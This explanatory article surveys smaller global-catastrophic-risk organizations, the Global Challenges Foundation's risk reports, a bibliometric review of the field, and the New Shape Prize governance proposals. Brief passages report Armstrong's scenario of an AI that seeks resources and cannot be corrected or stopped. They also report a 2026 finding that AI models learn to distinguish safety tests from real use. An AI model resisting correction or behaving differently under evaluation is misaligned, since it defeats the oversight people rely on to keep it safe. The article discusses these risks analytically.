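# Smaller and regional organizations working on global catastrophic risk

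## What are these organizations, and what do they work on?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, very large volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. An existential risk is the most severe kind, which could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

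Researchers at two English universities did much to turn these worries into a field of study. Outside the universities, various foundations, think tanks and charities, some of them tiny, work on the same disasters. One studies how to grow seaweed after a nuclear war, and another tries to get newspapers to cover AI. They disagree about which disasters deserve attention, partly because they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

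### How bad is catastrophic?

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Six years later he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book that brought "global catastrophic risk" into use. According to the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, while one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped unharmed. The editors saw no need to set a cut-off in between. Later writers tend to quote 10 million deaths as the threshold, as Sundaram and Mani (2025) do in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office. Bostrom and Ćirković gave that figure only as one they thought safely large enough to qualify.

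*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) for the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit in Stockholm, set a much higher threshold. It described events that would kill roughly a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact", as quoted by Gizmodo. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, some eighty times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure. The foundation's later *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* is less definite. It says that a precise cut-off may not be possible or meaningful, and reports that people have sometimes meant an event that would "kill or seriously harm" more than 10 percent of humanity. Because that wording includes serious harm, it would cover a famine that killed 100 million people and left a billion malnourished, even though the deaths alone would fall well short of 10 percent.

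Whether a past disaster counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million by the highest estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite, so it reached 10 million deaths by some counts but not others. It killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate, killed 5.4% of the people then alive. The Black Death is one of the very few events in recorded history that might have killed a tenth. Sundaram and Mani put its toll above half of the global population, which looks more like a high estimate for Europe alone. In 2022, the climate and collapse researcher Luke Kemp and his co-authors proposed a stricter test, which they wanted no known disaster to meet. It requires that a quarter of humanity die and that critical systems such as food be severely disrupted, within years or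 decades.

The funder Coefficient Giving, under its former name Open Philanthropy, defined global catastrophic risks as ones bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards up to extinction. This definition includes outcomes with few or no deaths. Requiring a tenth of the world's population to die conflicts with the usual scheme, in which existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic ones, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship is a standard example of an existential catastrophe and need not kill that many people. Sundaram and Mani call the one-tenth threshold arbitrary but describe it as the field's shorthand. Their own working definition keeps it, with an altered course for humanity as the alternative test.

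### Prevention, response and resilience

An organization can work on prevention, response, or resilience. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response contains it before it becomes global, and resilience is the capacity to survive it and recover.

Asteroid impacts illustrate the difference between prevention, response and resilience. Sundaram and Mani describe an analysis by Shahar Avin and colleagues in which three things must go wrong before an impact becomes a global catastrophe: nobody can deflect the asteroid, a dust cloud spreads over a large area, and the loss of sunlight disrupts the food system. Deflecting the asteroid is prevention, and growing food without sunlight is resilience. Response can do little in this case because nobody knows how to remove dust from the upper atmosphere, but in a pandemic, response measures such as quarantine, masks and air filtration may be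 most of the work.

A group's position on this line largely explains how it thinks about AI. If an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone, there will be no survivors to feed, so the only useful work is prevention. People who find that scenario likely will see stockpiles and emergency crops as a distraction. If AI instead does its damage by helping someone shut down power grids or engineer a crop disease, it is one more cause of disasters that resilience groups already plan for, and their work is useful whatever the cause.

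ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, makes this second argument. In its review of its work in 2025, it lists engineered pandemics, crop pathogens and large-scale cybercrime among the things AI might bring about, and adds that an AI race could raise the risk of nuclear war. The review also includes an appeal for donations, in a year when many donors were thinking about AI, so ALLFED had reason to stress the connection. But its reasoning does not depend on that motive, because a failed harvest calls for the same substitute foods whether or not AI contributed to it.

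The three categories are rough, and ALLFED works in more than one. Its researchers have also studied how to fit emergency air filters in workplaces so that power stations keep running in a severe pandemic, work that is closer to response.

### Five organizations

"Smaller" here is relative to the large university centers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Sundaram and Mani date to 2011, is still open. A commenter on FJehn's *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* (2023) counted 31 people on the Oxford institute's team page and 35 full-time staff at Cambridge.

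Smaller organizations can have nearly as many people as larger ones. ALLFED has a team of 26, according to Westword's *This Organization Is Working on a Post-Apocalypse Food Plan*. The main thing the smaller groups lack is the backing of a famous university.

Laszlo Szombatfalvy created the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 with a gift of 500 million Swedish kronor. According to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he was born in Budapest in 1927, worked as a professional illusionist, fled to Sweden in 1956 and made a fortune on the stock market. He believed that the biggest threats come from the world's inability to deal with them together. The foundation still follows this view, and its *About* gives its mission as facilitating changes in global governance.

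According to ALLFED's *Our History*, the idea for the organization came from a paper that the engineer David Denkenberger read in 2011. The paper suggested that fungi would restore the planet after a catastrophe and perhaps prepare it for some future intelligent life. Denkenberger wondered why people could not survive by eating the fungi. With Joshua Pearce, he wrote *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), about foods that could replace ordinary crops. Ray Taylor, who had worked on disaster preparedness as a medic in Madagascar, read the book and got in touch, and he and Denkenberger founded ALLFED in 2017.

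The Existential Risk Observatory works on public opinion. Otto Barten, a sustainable energy engineer, started the group in Amsterdam in 2021. He had decided that existential risks mattered even more than climate, according to his OECD author page, *Otto Barten*. In its announcement, the group said it aimed to reduce human extinction risks in general by informing the public debate. Its method has stayed the same, but Barten has more recently described its aim as reducing existential risk from AI, through the media, events, research and policy advice.

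The remaining two are the Millennium Project and the Institute for Law & AI. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers with branches in many countries, dates from the 1990s, before Bostrom introduced his term. The Institute for Law & AI started in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, with a broad interest in what law could do for the long-term future, and now focuses on AI, as its current name reflects.

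| Organization | Founded | Base | Founders | Main activity | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2012 | Stockholm | Laszlo Szombatfalvy | Risk reports; support for reform of global governance | Policymakers, researchers, opinion leaders |
| ALLFED | 2017 | Lafayette, Colorado, with remote staff worldwide | David Denkenberger, Ray Taylor | Research and trials on food after catastrophes | Governments, companies |
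| Existential Risk Observatory | 2021 | Amsterdam | Otto Barten | Media work, events, research and policy advice | General public |
| Millennium Project | 1996 | Washington, D.C. | Jerome Glenn, Theodore Gordon | Futures research through national branches | United Nations, governments |
| Institute for Law & AI | 2020, as the Legal Priorities Project | United States | Christoph Winter and colleagues | Legal research and advice | Policymakers, legal scholars |

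Four of the five organizations work mainly on prevention, while the fifth, ALLFED, focuses on resilience. Of those four, the Observatory and the law institute concentrate on AI, and the Millennium Project campaigns for the United Nations to govern artificial general intelligence. But the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report covers five topics, and the only one on AI is its use in military decisions.

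### What the field has published

The best evidence of how much such groups contribute to research is a count of publications in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic review of its kind. Florian Jehn, the lead author, and one co-author worked at ALLFED, three other co-authors were at the Cambridge centre, and Denkenberger commented on drafts. The researchers were therefore largely measuring their own field, although they published their code and data for anyone to check.

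On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document with the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in its title, abstract or, where available, full text. They found 3,437 documents, but many were irrelevant because people also write about the existential risk to an industry or a single patient.

The team sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. Each shared reference adds to the link between two documents, but it counts for less the more often the whole set cites it. A famous book cited by 200 documents adds only 1/200 to a link, while an obscure article cited by just two adds 1/2. Without this correction, nearly all the documents would look related because they cite Bostrom. Software then grouped the documents by the strength of their links. About half of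 the 3,437 had little or no connection to the main network and were dropped, though the team checked them by hand for anything important. The team also read titles and abstracts in each group and voted to remove the groups unrelated to the subject. The final analysis covers 1,105 documents.

Ten clusters remained. Four cover particular dangers or technologies: AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnologies. Three cover responses: governing the risks, managing and mitigating them, and feeding people after a disaster. The other three cover the field's founding texts, how people reason about risk, and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

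The number of documents published each year grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew, probably because researchers turned to COVID-19. Food security first appeared as a cluster in 2015. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of a year's publications, and climate change for slightly less.

Surprisingly, nuclear war has no cluster. People have studied it since 1945 but seldom use either search phrase, so the search missed much of their work. Jehn's own paper on seaweed after a nuclear war is missing for the same reason. The search probably undercounts AI work too, since much of the technical work appears on online forums that OpenAlex does not cover. The true share of AI in the field's thinking must be well above a quarter.

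Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications in the Jehn review. Sundaram and Mani used a different database, Scopus, and found a similar share of 64.8%, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa. Sundaram also co-wrote the Jehn review. About three quarters of the authors covered by the Jehn review are men, including the ten most prolific.

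Among those ten, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Denkenberger have published the most. ALLFED reports that four of the ten have ties to it. That is remarkable for a charity of a couple of dozen people, but a small team that co-authors its papers rises quickly in such a ranking. Jehn and colleagues found that a small group of authors writes most of the food security literature, more so than in other clusters. The most cited authors are Bostrom, Ćirković and Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* compares the risks to humanity.

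Jehn had faced these objections in 2023, when he posted a similar ranking from a different database. One reader pointed out that the method would make the University of Louisville the fifth most productive organization in existential risk because of a single productive author, and that the list left out researchers who had contributed more than many of those on it. Jehn answered that the list showed what people in the field regard as part of it, and did not measure anyone's worth. The newer figure seems best read the same way. ALLFED dominates the academic literature on one neglected question, but the count doesn't show whether anyone outside has acted on the answers.

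Jehn and colleagues list acting on research findings as one of the field's difficulties. Many governments leave these risks out of their national assessments, and the charts that officials use to compare dangers can make a global catastrophe look only a little worse than a bad flood. Most agencies deal with one hazard each, so none is responsible for the whole category. The field has no journal of its own, and its few conferences are almost all in Britain and the United States. Jehn and colleagues want more research on nuclear war and ecological collapse, without reducing research on AI, and they suggest regional research hubs closer to national policymakers. Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly devoted to these risks, and for Latin America they name one young think tank, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales.

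## What do the Global Challenges Foundation's risk reports say, and where does AI fit?

The Global Challenges Foundation published its first major report on catastrophic risk in 2015 and its latest in December 2025. Both discuss the dangers of AI, but the first focuses on AI so capable that nobody could control it, and the latest on software that advises military commanders.

### An investor's idea of risk

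Laszlo Szombatfalvy, who set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 and died in 2022, spent much of his working life judging financial risk. He first studied law in Budapest, then switched to art, which was the least politically sensitive subject at the time, according to the foundation. In Sweden he became a full-time stockbroker. His book *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* (2009) is about the largest threats to humanity.

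Szombatfalvy's preface to the 2015 report defines risk as the damage an extreme disaster could do multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing 100 million people is as bad as a 0.0125% chance of losing all eight billion, because both come to a million expected deaths. He thought that scientists and journalists hid unlikely but extreme dangers by describing only the most likely outcome. As a result, he argued, politicians had never discussed what probability of a global catastrophe they would accept, and some of the probabilities were much higher than people would tolerate in everyday life.

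He also said that governments failed to act even on risks they acknowledged because those risks need global decisions, and no global body has the power to make them. This belief explains why so much of the foundation's reports is about international institutions, and why the foundation launched a prize in 2016 for better ways of making such decisions.

### Twelve risks with "infinite impact"

The 2015 report is *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Dennis Pamlin, who managed the project at the foundation, wrote most of it, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the chapter on the risks themselves.

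*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* drew its list from a search of the academic literature for dangers that might end civilization. It left out any that people could do nothing about, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst, and compared the rest with the priorities of leading organizations. Participants at two workshops in January 2014, one with risk experts in Oxford and one at the London office of the insurer Munich Re, then reviewed the list. They removed nothing and added one risk, global system collapse.

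| Class | Risks |
|---|---|
| Current | Extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse |
| Exogenic (the cause lies outside human control) | Major asteroid impact, super-volcano |
| Emerging | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, unknown consequences |
| Global policy | Future bad global governance |

Pamlin and Armstrong call what these have in common "infinite impact", meaning an outcome in which all human life ends, or in which civilization collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They compared it to what insurers and investors call the risk of ruin, the chance of losing all one's capital. An investor who loses everything has nothing left to invest to earn it back, so a bet with good average returns can still be a terrible one if it risks ruin.

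Szombatfalvy's formula can't rank risks if their losses are infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is infinite, so a government with a limited budget would have to treat a 0.00003% chance the same as a 10% chance. Pamlin and Armstrong said that they did not mean "infinite" literally. But they also wrote that no gain could outweigh even a small probability of such an outcome, which is how one would reason about a literally infinite loss. They avoid the problem in their own tables by comparing only probabilities.

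They mostly gathered existing estimates for those probabilities. They called the results placeholders and planned to refine them later with expert surveys, simulations and fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into a big one. The figures cover the next 100 years, or 200 for climate change. Most risks have two figures: the chance of reaching a threshold beyond which civilization might begin to collapse, and the chance of the infinite impact itself. The second is usually much smaller, presumably because humanity might stop the collapse or recover from it.

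For AI, Pamlin and Armstrong gave a range of 0 to 10% for both. Armstrong reasoned that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to become more intelligent and gather as many resources as possible, because these are useful for almost any goal. Unless its goals specifically included the survival and value of humanity, it would end up creating a world without people. He therefore thought AI was unusual among the twelve risks in being more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. He also thought such an AI could be a powerful tool against most of the other risks.

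A range from zero to 10% suggests that the probability for AI is close to unknown, but it still affects how AI compares with the other risks. The highest figure for the infinite impact of any other risk was 0.1%. If there were a 10% chance that the true figure for AI was 10%, and a 90% chance that it was zero, the average would be 1%, ten times that.

Pamlin and Armstrong gave no figures for global system collapse or for the chance that an ecological catastrophe would have infinite impact. They also gave none for bad global governance, the risk closest to the foundation's own mission. Armstrong explained that long-term political forecasts are unreliable and that there is no impartial way to say whether a worldwide dictatorship is worse than billions of deaths.

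### Is extinction likelier than a car crash?

The 2016 report, by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, drew wide press coverage for comparing the risks of human extinction and car crashes. A full-page quotation in it gave a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, citing the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. If that figure was right, according to the quotation, a typical person was "more than five times" as likely to die through human extinction as in a car crash.

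The calculation takes two steps. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% in any year, the chance of surviving that year is 0.999. Assuming that the risk stays the same, the chance of surviving 100 years in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.905. The chance of extinction within the century is the remainder:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

*Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016) put an American's chance of dying in a car crash at 1 in 9,395 a year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime. (Geier converted the lifetime figure to 1.2%, but it is 0.8%.) An extinction risk of 0.1% a year would be more than nine times the annual car-crash risk of about 0.011%, so the claim of "more than five times" was cautious, if one accepts the 0.1%.

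But the 0.1% was an assumption in an economic model, not an estimate. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, traces how it came to look like one. Economists who weigh costs today against benefits in the distant future have to decide how much the welfare of future people should count. Nicholas Stern counted it as much as anyone else's, except for the chance that something might wipe humanity out before those people are born. He set that chance at 0.1% a year in his model, so someone living a century from now counts for about 90% as much as someone alive today. Stern needed a small number for this purpose and had not tried to measure the real risk.

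A Tumblr user, described as a mathematician in Cook's *The end is nigh!* (2016), pointed out the mistake within days. The Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group that employed most of the authors, published a correction that accepted the criticism and linked to it. According to Sandman, the main text had said only that Stern "suggested" the figure, and other passages made clear that nobody can estimate the annual risk reliably. The word "estimate" appeared in the full-page quotation, which *The Atlantic* built its article around. The magazine also corrected its article, but the correction gave 0.1% as .01 instead of .001. The number also spread without any warning. Symons's *Existential risk #1*, for instance, presented 9.5% as the report's finding.

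Sandman thought the error did little damage to the report's main point, which was that people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and should do the same for unlikely catastrophes. That seems right, but the comparison itself still depends on how likely extinction is. A 1 in 9,395 chance of dying in a car crash each year adds up to about 1.1% over a century, so extinction is the greater danger to the average person only if its chance this century is higher than that. In the foundation's 2015 figures, the infinite-impact risks other than AI add up to less than 0.2%, and some of that is for permanent collapse, which would leave survivors. If the AI risk is anywhere in the upper part of its range, the total is well above 1.1%. On those figures, whether extinction is more dangerous than car crashes depends almost entirely on AI.

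Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered nuclear war and pandemics the most likely catastrophes over the following five years, and placed AI in a lower group with climate change and geoengineering. They expected AI to cause "massive disruption" only in the longer run. Their concern about pandemics looked well founded when COVID-19 appeared less than four years later, although it fell far short of their threshold for a global catastrophe.

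### From twelve risks to five

The foundation's website describes the 2016 report as the first in its Global Catastrophic Risks series. PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017) describes the next report as the third annual one, so it counts the twelve-risk volume as the first.

The 2017 edition added material on the official bodies and rules that already existed for managing climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes. AI came at the end, in one of three articles on the state of research. The other two were on climate tipping points and nuclear war. In 2018 the Global Challenges Foundation was still seeking out people who worried about where AI was heading. The contributors to its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* (2018) include Allan Dafoe, a political scientist known for his work on governing AI, and two people from the Future of Life Institute,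 an American organization that had been warning about advanced AI for several years.

The series was annual in those years, but the foundation now publishes it every two years. The current edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), came out on 15 December 2025 and covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. Each risk gets a two-page overview followed by an expert's article on one aspect of it.

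Since 2015, the foundation has dropped supervolcanoes, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and global system collapse from its list of risks. Surprisingly, so soon after COVID-19, it has also dropped pandemics, unless one counts biological weapons under weapons of mass destruction. In *Forward*, the report's foreword, Jens Orback, a strategic adviser to the foundation, introduces the five risks as today's most threatening but doesn't explain how the foundation chose them. A plausible reason is that governments already have treaties, talks or United Nations programs on all five, which suits a foundation devoted to global governance, but that reasoning would also include pandemics.

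Bad governance is no longer on the list of risks, but the authors now treat it as part of every other risk. According to the foundation, they all agree that the world needs better global governance. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026) reports that they find the current system fragmented and losing legitimacy, and that they call for poorer countries and civil society to have a fair say in the rules. Szombatfalvy made the same diagnosis in 2015 but put more emphasis on a body that could make decisions for the whole world.

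### AI as a military problem

Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University in the United States, wrote the article on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. Garcia (2025) is mainly concerned with decision support systems, which analyze intelligence data and recommend actions to commanders. Several countries already use them on the battlefield. Supporters hope they will bring faster decisions, more accurate targeting and fewer casualties.

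Garcia worries most about escalation. If two hostile countries both use these systems in a crisis, each knows the other can act faster, so each has less time to check what its own software recommends. The software learned from past data and can behave unpredictably in new situations, which a crisis will probably produce. The enemy may also have fed it false information. A commander who can't see how the software reached its recommendation, and has no time for a fuller analysis, is likely to follow it. Both sides may then be responding to each other's machines, and people may lose control of a conflict they started.

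Garcia considers this most dangerous in the systems that command nuclear weapons. AI used for early warning could raise a false alarm. AI could also undermine deterrence, which depends on each country's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. A government that loses this confidence has a reason to use its weapons early. The laws of war require someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Garcia warns that if a commander merely approves what the software suggests, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for a mistake.

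Garcia's argument is mostly about what could happen. The article doesn't describe a crisis that a decision support system made worse, or give a probability that such a system will lead to catastrophe. Its only route to hundreds of millions of deaths is nuclear war, which the report covers in its chapter on weapons of mass destruction. In the 2026 report, AI is therefore mostly something that could make another risk on the list worse. Pamlin and Armstrong had also mentioned AI-enabled warfare, but in their summary it took up part of one sentence, after the discussion of extinction.

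Garcia describes three diplomatic efforts to deal with military AI:

- **The Geneva talks.** Governments, including all the major military powers, have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017. They work by consensus and have produced no binding agreement. They still disagree about what counts as meaningful human control of a weapon, and about how the laws of war apply to decision support.
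- **The summits on responsible military AI.** Coalitions of small and middle-sized countries led these in 2023 and 2024. The resulting principles are voluntary, and a country that ignores them faces no penalty.
- **The General Assembly.** By Garcia's count, a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes. A broader one on military AI received 165 in November 2024, with two countries against. The assembly could also take over the treaty talks and decide by a two-thirds majority, but the major powers might not support the result.

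Garcia wants permanent international institutions for this work and measures to build confidence between rival militaries. Garcia also says governments should be more open about the AI they have, and there should be clear legal responsibility for the harm it does. Developers should build ethical and legal requirements into military AI from the start, which Garcia calls "responsibility by design". The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military, of which Garcia is a member, gave its 2025 report nearly the same title.

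All of this is hard to object to, partly because it is so general. Garcia doesn't call for a ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, for example, or explain how one country could check what another's software does. Orback is a little more specific in the foreword, describing a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons as urgent, but also complex and difficult.

### Should the foundation have covered loss of control?

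The escalating machines that Garcia describes do roughly what their owners built them to do, but too fast and with too little supervision. Armstrong described a different danger in 2015, in which an AI pursues its own goals and people cannot correct or stop it. Neither Garcia nor Orback discusses that possibility.

There are good reasons to concentrate on military AI. Armies already use it, so diplomats can see the problem without accepting any forecast about future technology. There are also negotiations to influence, and votes in the General Assembly suggest that most governments are interested. Garcia points out that most work on governing AI concerns civilian uses, so the military side is relatively neglected. The foundation's earlier attempts to put numbers on extinction also went badly. A minister can do little with a figure of 0 to 10%, and in the car crash episode a weak number quickly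 became a headline.

However, the argument from existing negotiations is weaker than it looks because, by Garcia's own account, years of talks have produced no binding rules and the voluntary principles have no means of enforcement. Governments also share a source of evidence on advanced AI, the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries back. Its first edition appeared in January 2025, almost a year before the foundation's report, and its second in February 2026. According to Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition recorded gold-medal performance in mathematics and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities.

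The second edition also reported that AI models were learning to tell a safety test from real use. This matters for loss of control because testing is one of the main ways developers check whether a model is safe. If a model can recognize a test, its good behavior during the test may reveal little about what it will do in real use. This makes dangerous goals harder to rule out, though it doesn't mean the model has them.

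Garcia and coauthors finished the report before AI's rapid progress in 2026, so they could not have described it. By December 2026, AI systems had gone far beyond competition mathematics, and machines that outperform people at most intellectual work were a much less remote prospect than when the report went to press. The foundation publishes a new edition only every two years, so its account of AI will probably stay the same until late 2027.

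The foundation could have covered both dangers, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has done in a single project. The project page, *Global Risk*, lists workshop memos on AI in nuclear command and on military integration, and another on artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). The two dangers need separate treatment because their remedies differ. For example, measures to build confidence between rival armies would do little about an AI that escaped control inside a company's laboratory.

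The omission is also hard to reconcile with Szombatfalvy's idea of risk. He complained that experts concentrated on the most likely outcomes and ignored unlikely ones that would be far worse. Asteroids are on the 2026 list, and Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that one at least 5 kilometers across hits the Earth about once every twenty million years, which is a chance of one in 200,000 per century. Even if every such impact killed everyone, an AI catastrophe that did the same would be an equal risk under Szombatfalvy's formula if its chance this century were also one in 200,000. Anyone who applies the formula and lists large asteroids but not loss of control has to believe that the chance of AI wiping out humanity this century is lower than that.

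## What came of the New Shape Prize for redesigning global governance?

The New Shape Prize was a competition to design a better way for the world to make decisions about its greatest dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation launched it in November 2016, offering $5 million, and announced three winners in May 2018. The competition led to a book and a small think tank, but none of the winning designs has been put into practice.

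### The problem the prize addressed

Greenhouse gases and viruses cross borders, but the power to make binding decisions about them stays mostly with national governments, which can refuse to join treaties or leave them. Dahl, Groff and Lopez-Claros give the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as an example in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*. Governments negotiated it in 1997, but it took effect only in 2005. The United States, then the largest emitter, never joined, so the treaty had little chance of meeting its goals for 2012. They also say that the world must leave 80% of its fossil fuel reserves in the ground, and that nobody has the authority to make countries give up that income or to decide how to share the losses.

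One remedy would be a stronger supranational body, an international organization whose decisions bind its member states. The UN Security Council already has this power in matters of war and peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Polls have found public support for supranational bodies, though governments are much less willing to give up power.

In its launch statement, the Global Challenges Foundation (2016) quoted its founder, Laszlo Szombatfalvy, as saying that the world was trying to solve "today's problems with yesterday's tools". The foundation wanted new ways of making global decisions rather than plans for dealing with any single risk. It said a new system would have to handle climate change, other environmental damage, violent conflict, extreme poverty and population growth. AI was not on the list, but one shortlisted entry in the foundation's *New Shape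 Prize Library* proposed a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks, an idea close to the UN body on AGI that the Millennium Project now wants.

### How the competition worked

Anyone could enter, in any of six languages. An entry could run to 9,250 words and had to explain how the design met seven criteria, which Fundit's *New Shape Prize* reproduces. Decisions had to serve all of humanity, come without crippling delays, and take effect. The system also had to raise enough money fairly, prevent wars, allow for its own revision, and stop officials from abusing their power.

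The fuller copy of the rules in AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017* also required that the design be possible to implement in the foreseeable future, which meant that major states had to find it acceptable. This requirement is hard to combine with the one that decisions take effect, because a powerful state is unlikely to accept a body that could overrule it.

The foundation planned to close the competition in May 2017 but accepted entries until September. It received 2,702 entries from 122 countries, according to the International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*. Regional panels reviewed all the entries, and a global panel then chose the semi-finalists. The International Environment Forum, to which two of the winners belong, reports about a hundred semi-finalists, while Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, reports around 60. Fourteen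 finalists presented their ideas in Stockholm in May 2018. They included a Romanian science fiction author with a plan for a league of sustainable cities, a Princeton student, and a physicist who wanted to base global governance on insurance.

The jury, which included a former president of Kiribati, chose three winners, and the foundation gave each of them $600,000, or $1.8 million in total. The rules had promised to distribute the full $5 million, and neither Democracy Without Borders nor the International Environment Forum explains the difference. This is only a guess, but the foundation may have kept some of the money to develop the ideas further, since it went on to support working groups, although the rules had described the $5 million as prize money for the shortlisted entries.

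### A world legislature with an army

The most ambitious winner was a plan to rewrite the UN Charter. It was submitted by the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had worked at the World Bank, the international lawyer Maja Groff, and the retired UN environment official Arthur Dahl. Their entry, which has the same title as their paper above, built on proposals that Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had made in the 1950s and 1960s.

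Their plan would turn the General Assembly into a legislature that could pass binding laws on security, peace and the global environment, with its powers listed in the Charter. At present, each country has one vote in the Assembly, and most resolutions are only recommendations. Under the plan, the three most populous countries, China, India and the United States, would have 40 seats each, and the number would fall in steps to one for each of the 40 smallest countries, for a total of 758. The top three would together hold 16% of the seats, ten times their present share of the votes but far below their share of the world's population, which is about 40%. National parliaments would choose the representatives at first, and voters would elect all of them after 16 years. A second chamber of people from civil society would start as an advisory body.

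An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council, and no country would have a veto. Important decisions would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous countries on the council and a majority of the other 16. Four of those eight could therefore block a decision together.

Enforcement under the plan would start with the International Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction would become compulsory for every UN member. Currently, the court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. If a state ignored a ruling, the General Assembly could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the UN could send in its own force of 500,000 to a million full-time volunteers, with no more than 3% from any one country. Meanwhile, all countries would disarm together over about ten years, keeping only the weapons they needed for a narrow form of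 self-defense.

Each country would help pay for all this by passing on a fixed share of its indirect taxes, such as value-added tax, as European Union members do. Lopez-Claros and colleagues calculated that 0.1% of the world's economic output in 2016 was $75.5 billion. They estimated that a standing force of 800,000 would cost about $70 billion a year, so the force alone would use almost all of a 0.1% contribution.

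The plan's main weakness is the difficulty of getting it adopted. Any amendment to the Charter needs the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council, which under the plan would lose their vetoes and, eventually, their nuclear weapons. If they refused, Lopez-Claros and colleagues would have the General Assembly press for an amendment to remove this requirement, but the same five countries could block that too. Failing that, most of the world's states could set up a new organization without them, as happened with the International Criminal Court. The United States, Russia and China never joined that court, and a new UN without them could hardly disarm them, even with a force of a million volunteers, because such a force could not safely compel a nuclear power to do anything.

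Lopez-Claros and colleagues knew that the plan would look unrealistic. They argued that a severe crisis can quickly change what governments will accept, citing the UN and the European Union, which both came out of the Second World War. The historical point is fair, but it means the plan might have to wait for the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

### Giving other people a say

Natalie Samarasinghe, who then ran the United Nations Association in Britain, wanted to avoid any change to the Charter. In *A Truly Global Partnership* (2018), she argued that Security Council reform was very unlikely to meet the competition's tests of effectiveness and acceptability. The jury gave equal prizes to her entry and to one that would abolish the Security Council.

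Samarasinghe's plan would give businesses, charities and youth organizations about half the seats on the governing bodies of UN agencies. The World Food Programme's board, for instance, would grow from 36 countries to 72 members, with 12 new seats for each group. Governments would choose the new members and could refuse any candidate. The plan follows the model of the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have made decisions alongside governments since 1919.

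The agencies would then hand over most of their development work, which took up about three quarters of UN funding, to outside organizations that bid for contracts. The UN could concentrate on jobs that others can't easily do, such as settling conflicts. This plan seems much more achievable than a world legislature, though its link to global catastrophes is weaker. It would also create a conflict of interest, because companies on an agency's board would help decide which tasks to put out to tender, and companies could then bid for them.

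The financial figures in the entry are wrong by a factor of 100. Samarasinghe suggested charging a fee to companies in the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business. Samarasinghe calculated that a 0.01% fee on companies worth a total of about $6,457 billion would raise $64.5 billion, more than the whole UN system costs in a year, but it would raise only about $0.65 billion. In another example, ten companies with revenue of $5 billion each pay 0.01%, which the entry gives as $500 million instead of $5 million. Samarasinghe did not present the $64.5 billion as a forecast, but relied on it to argue that there was "no shortage of money". Financing was one of the seven criteria.

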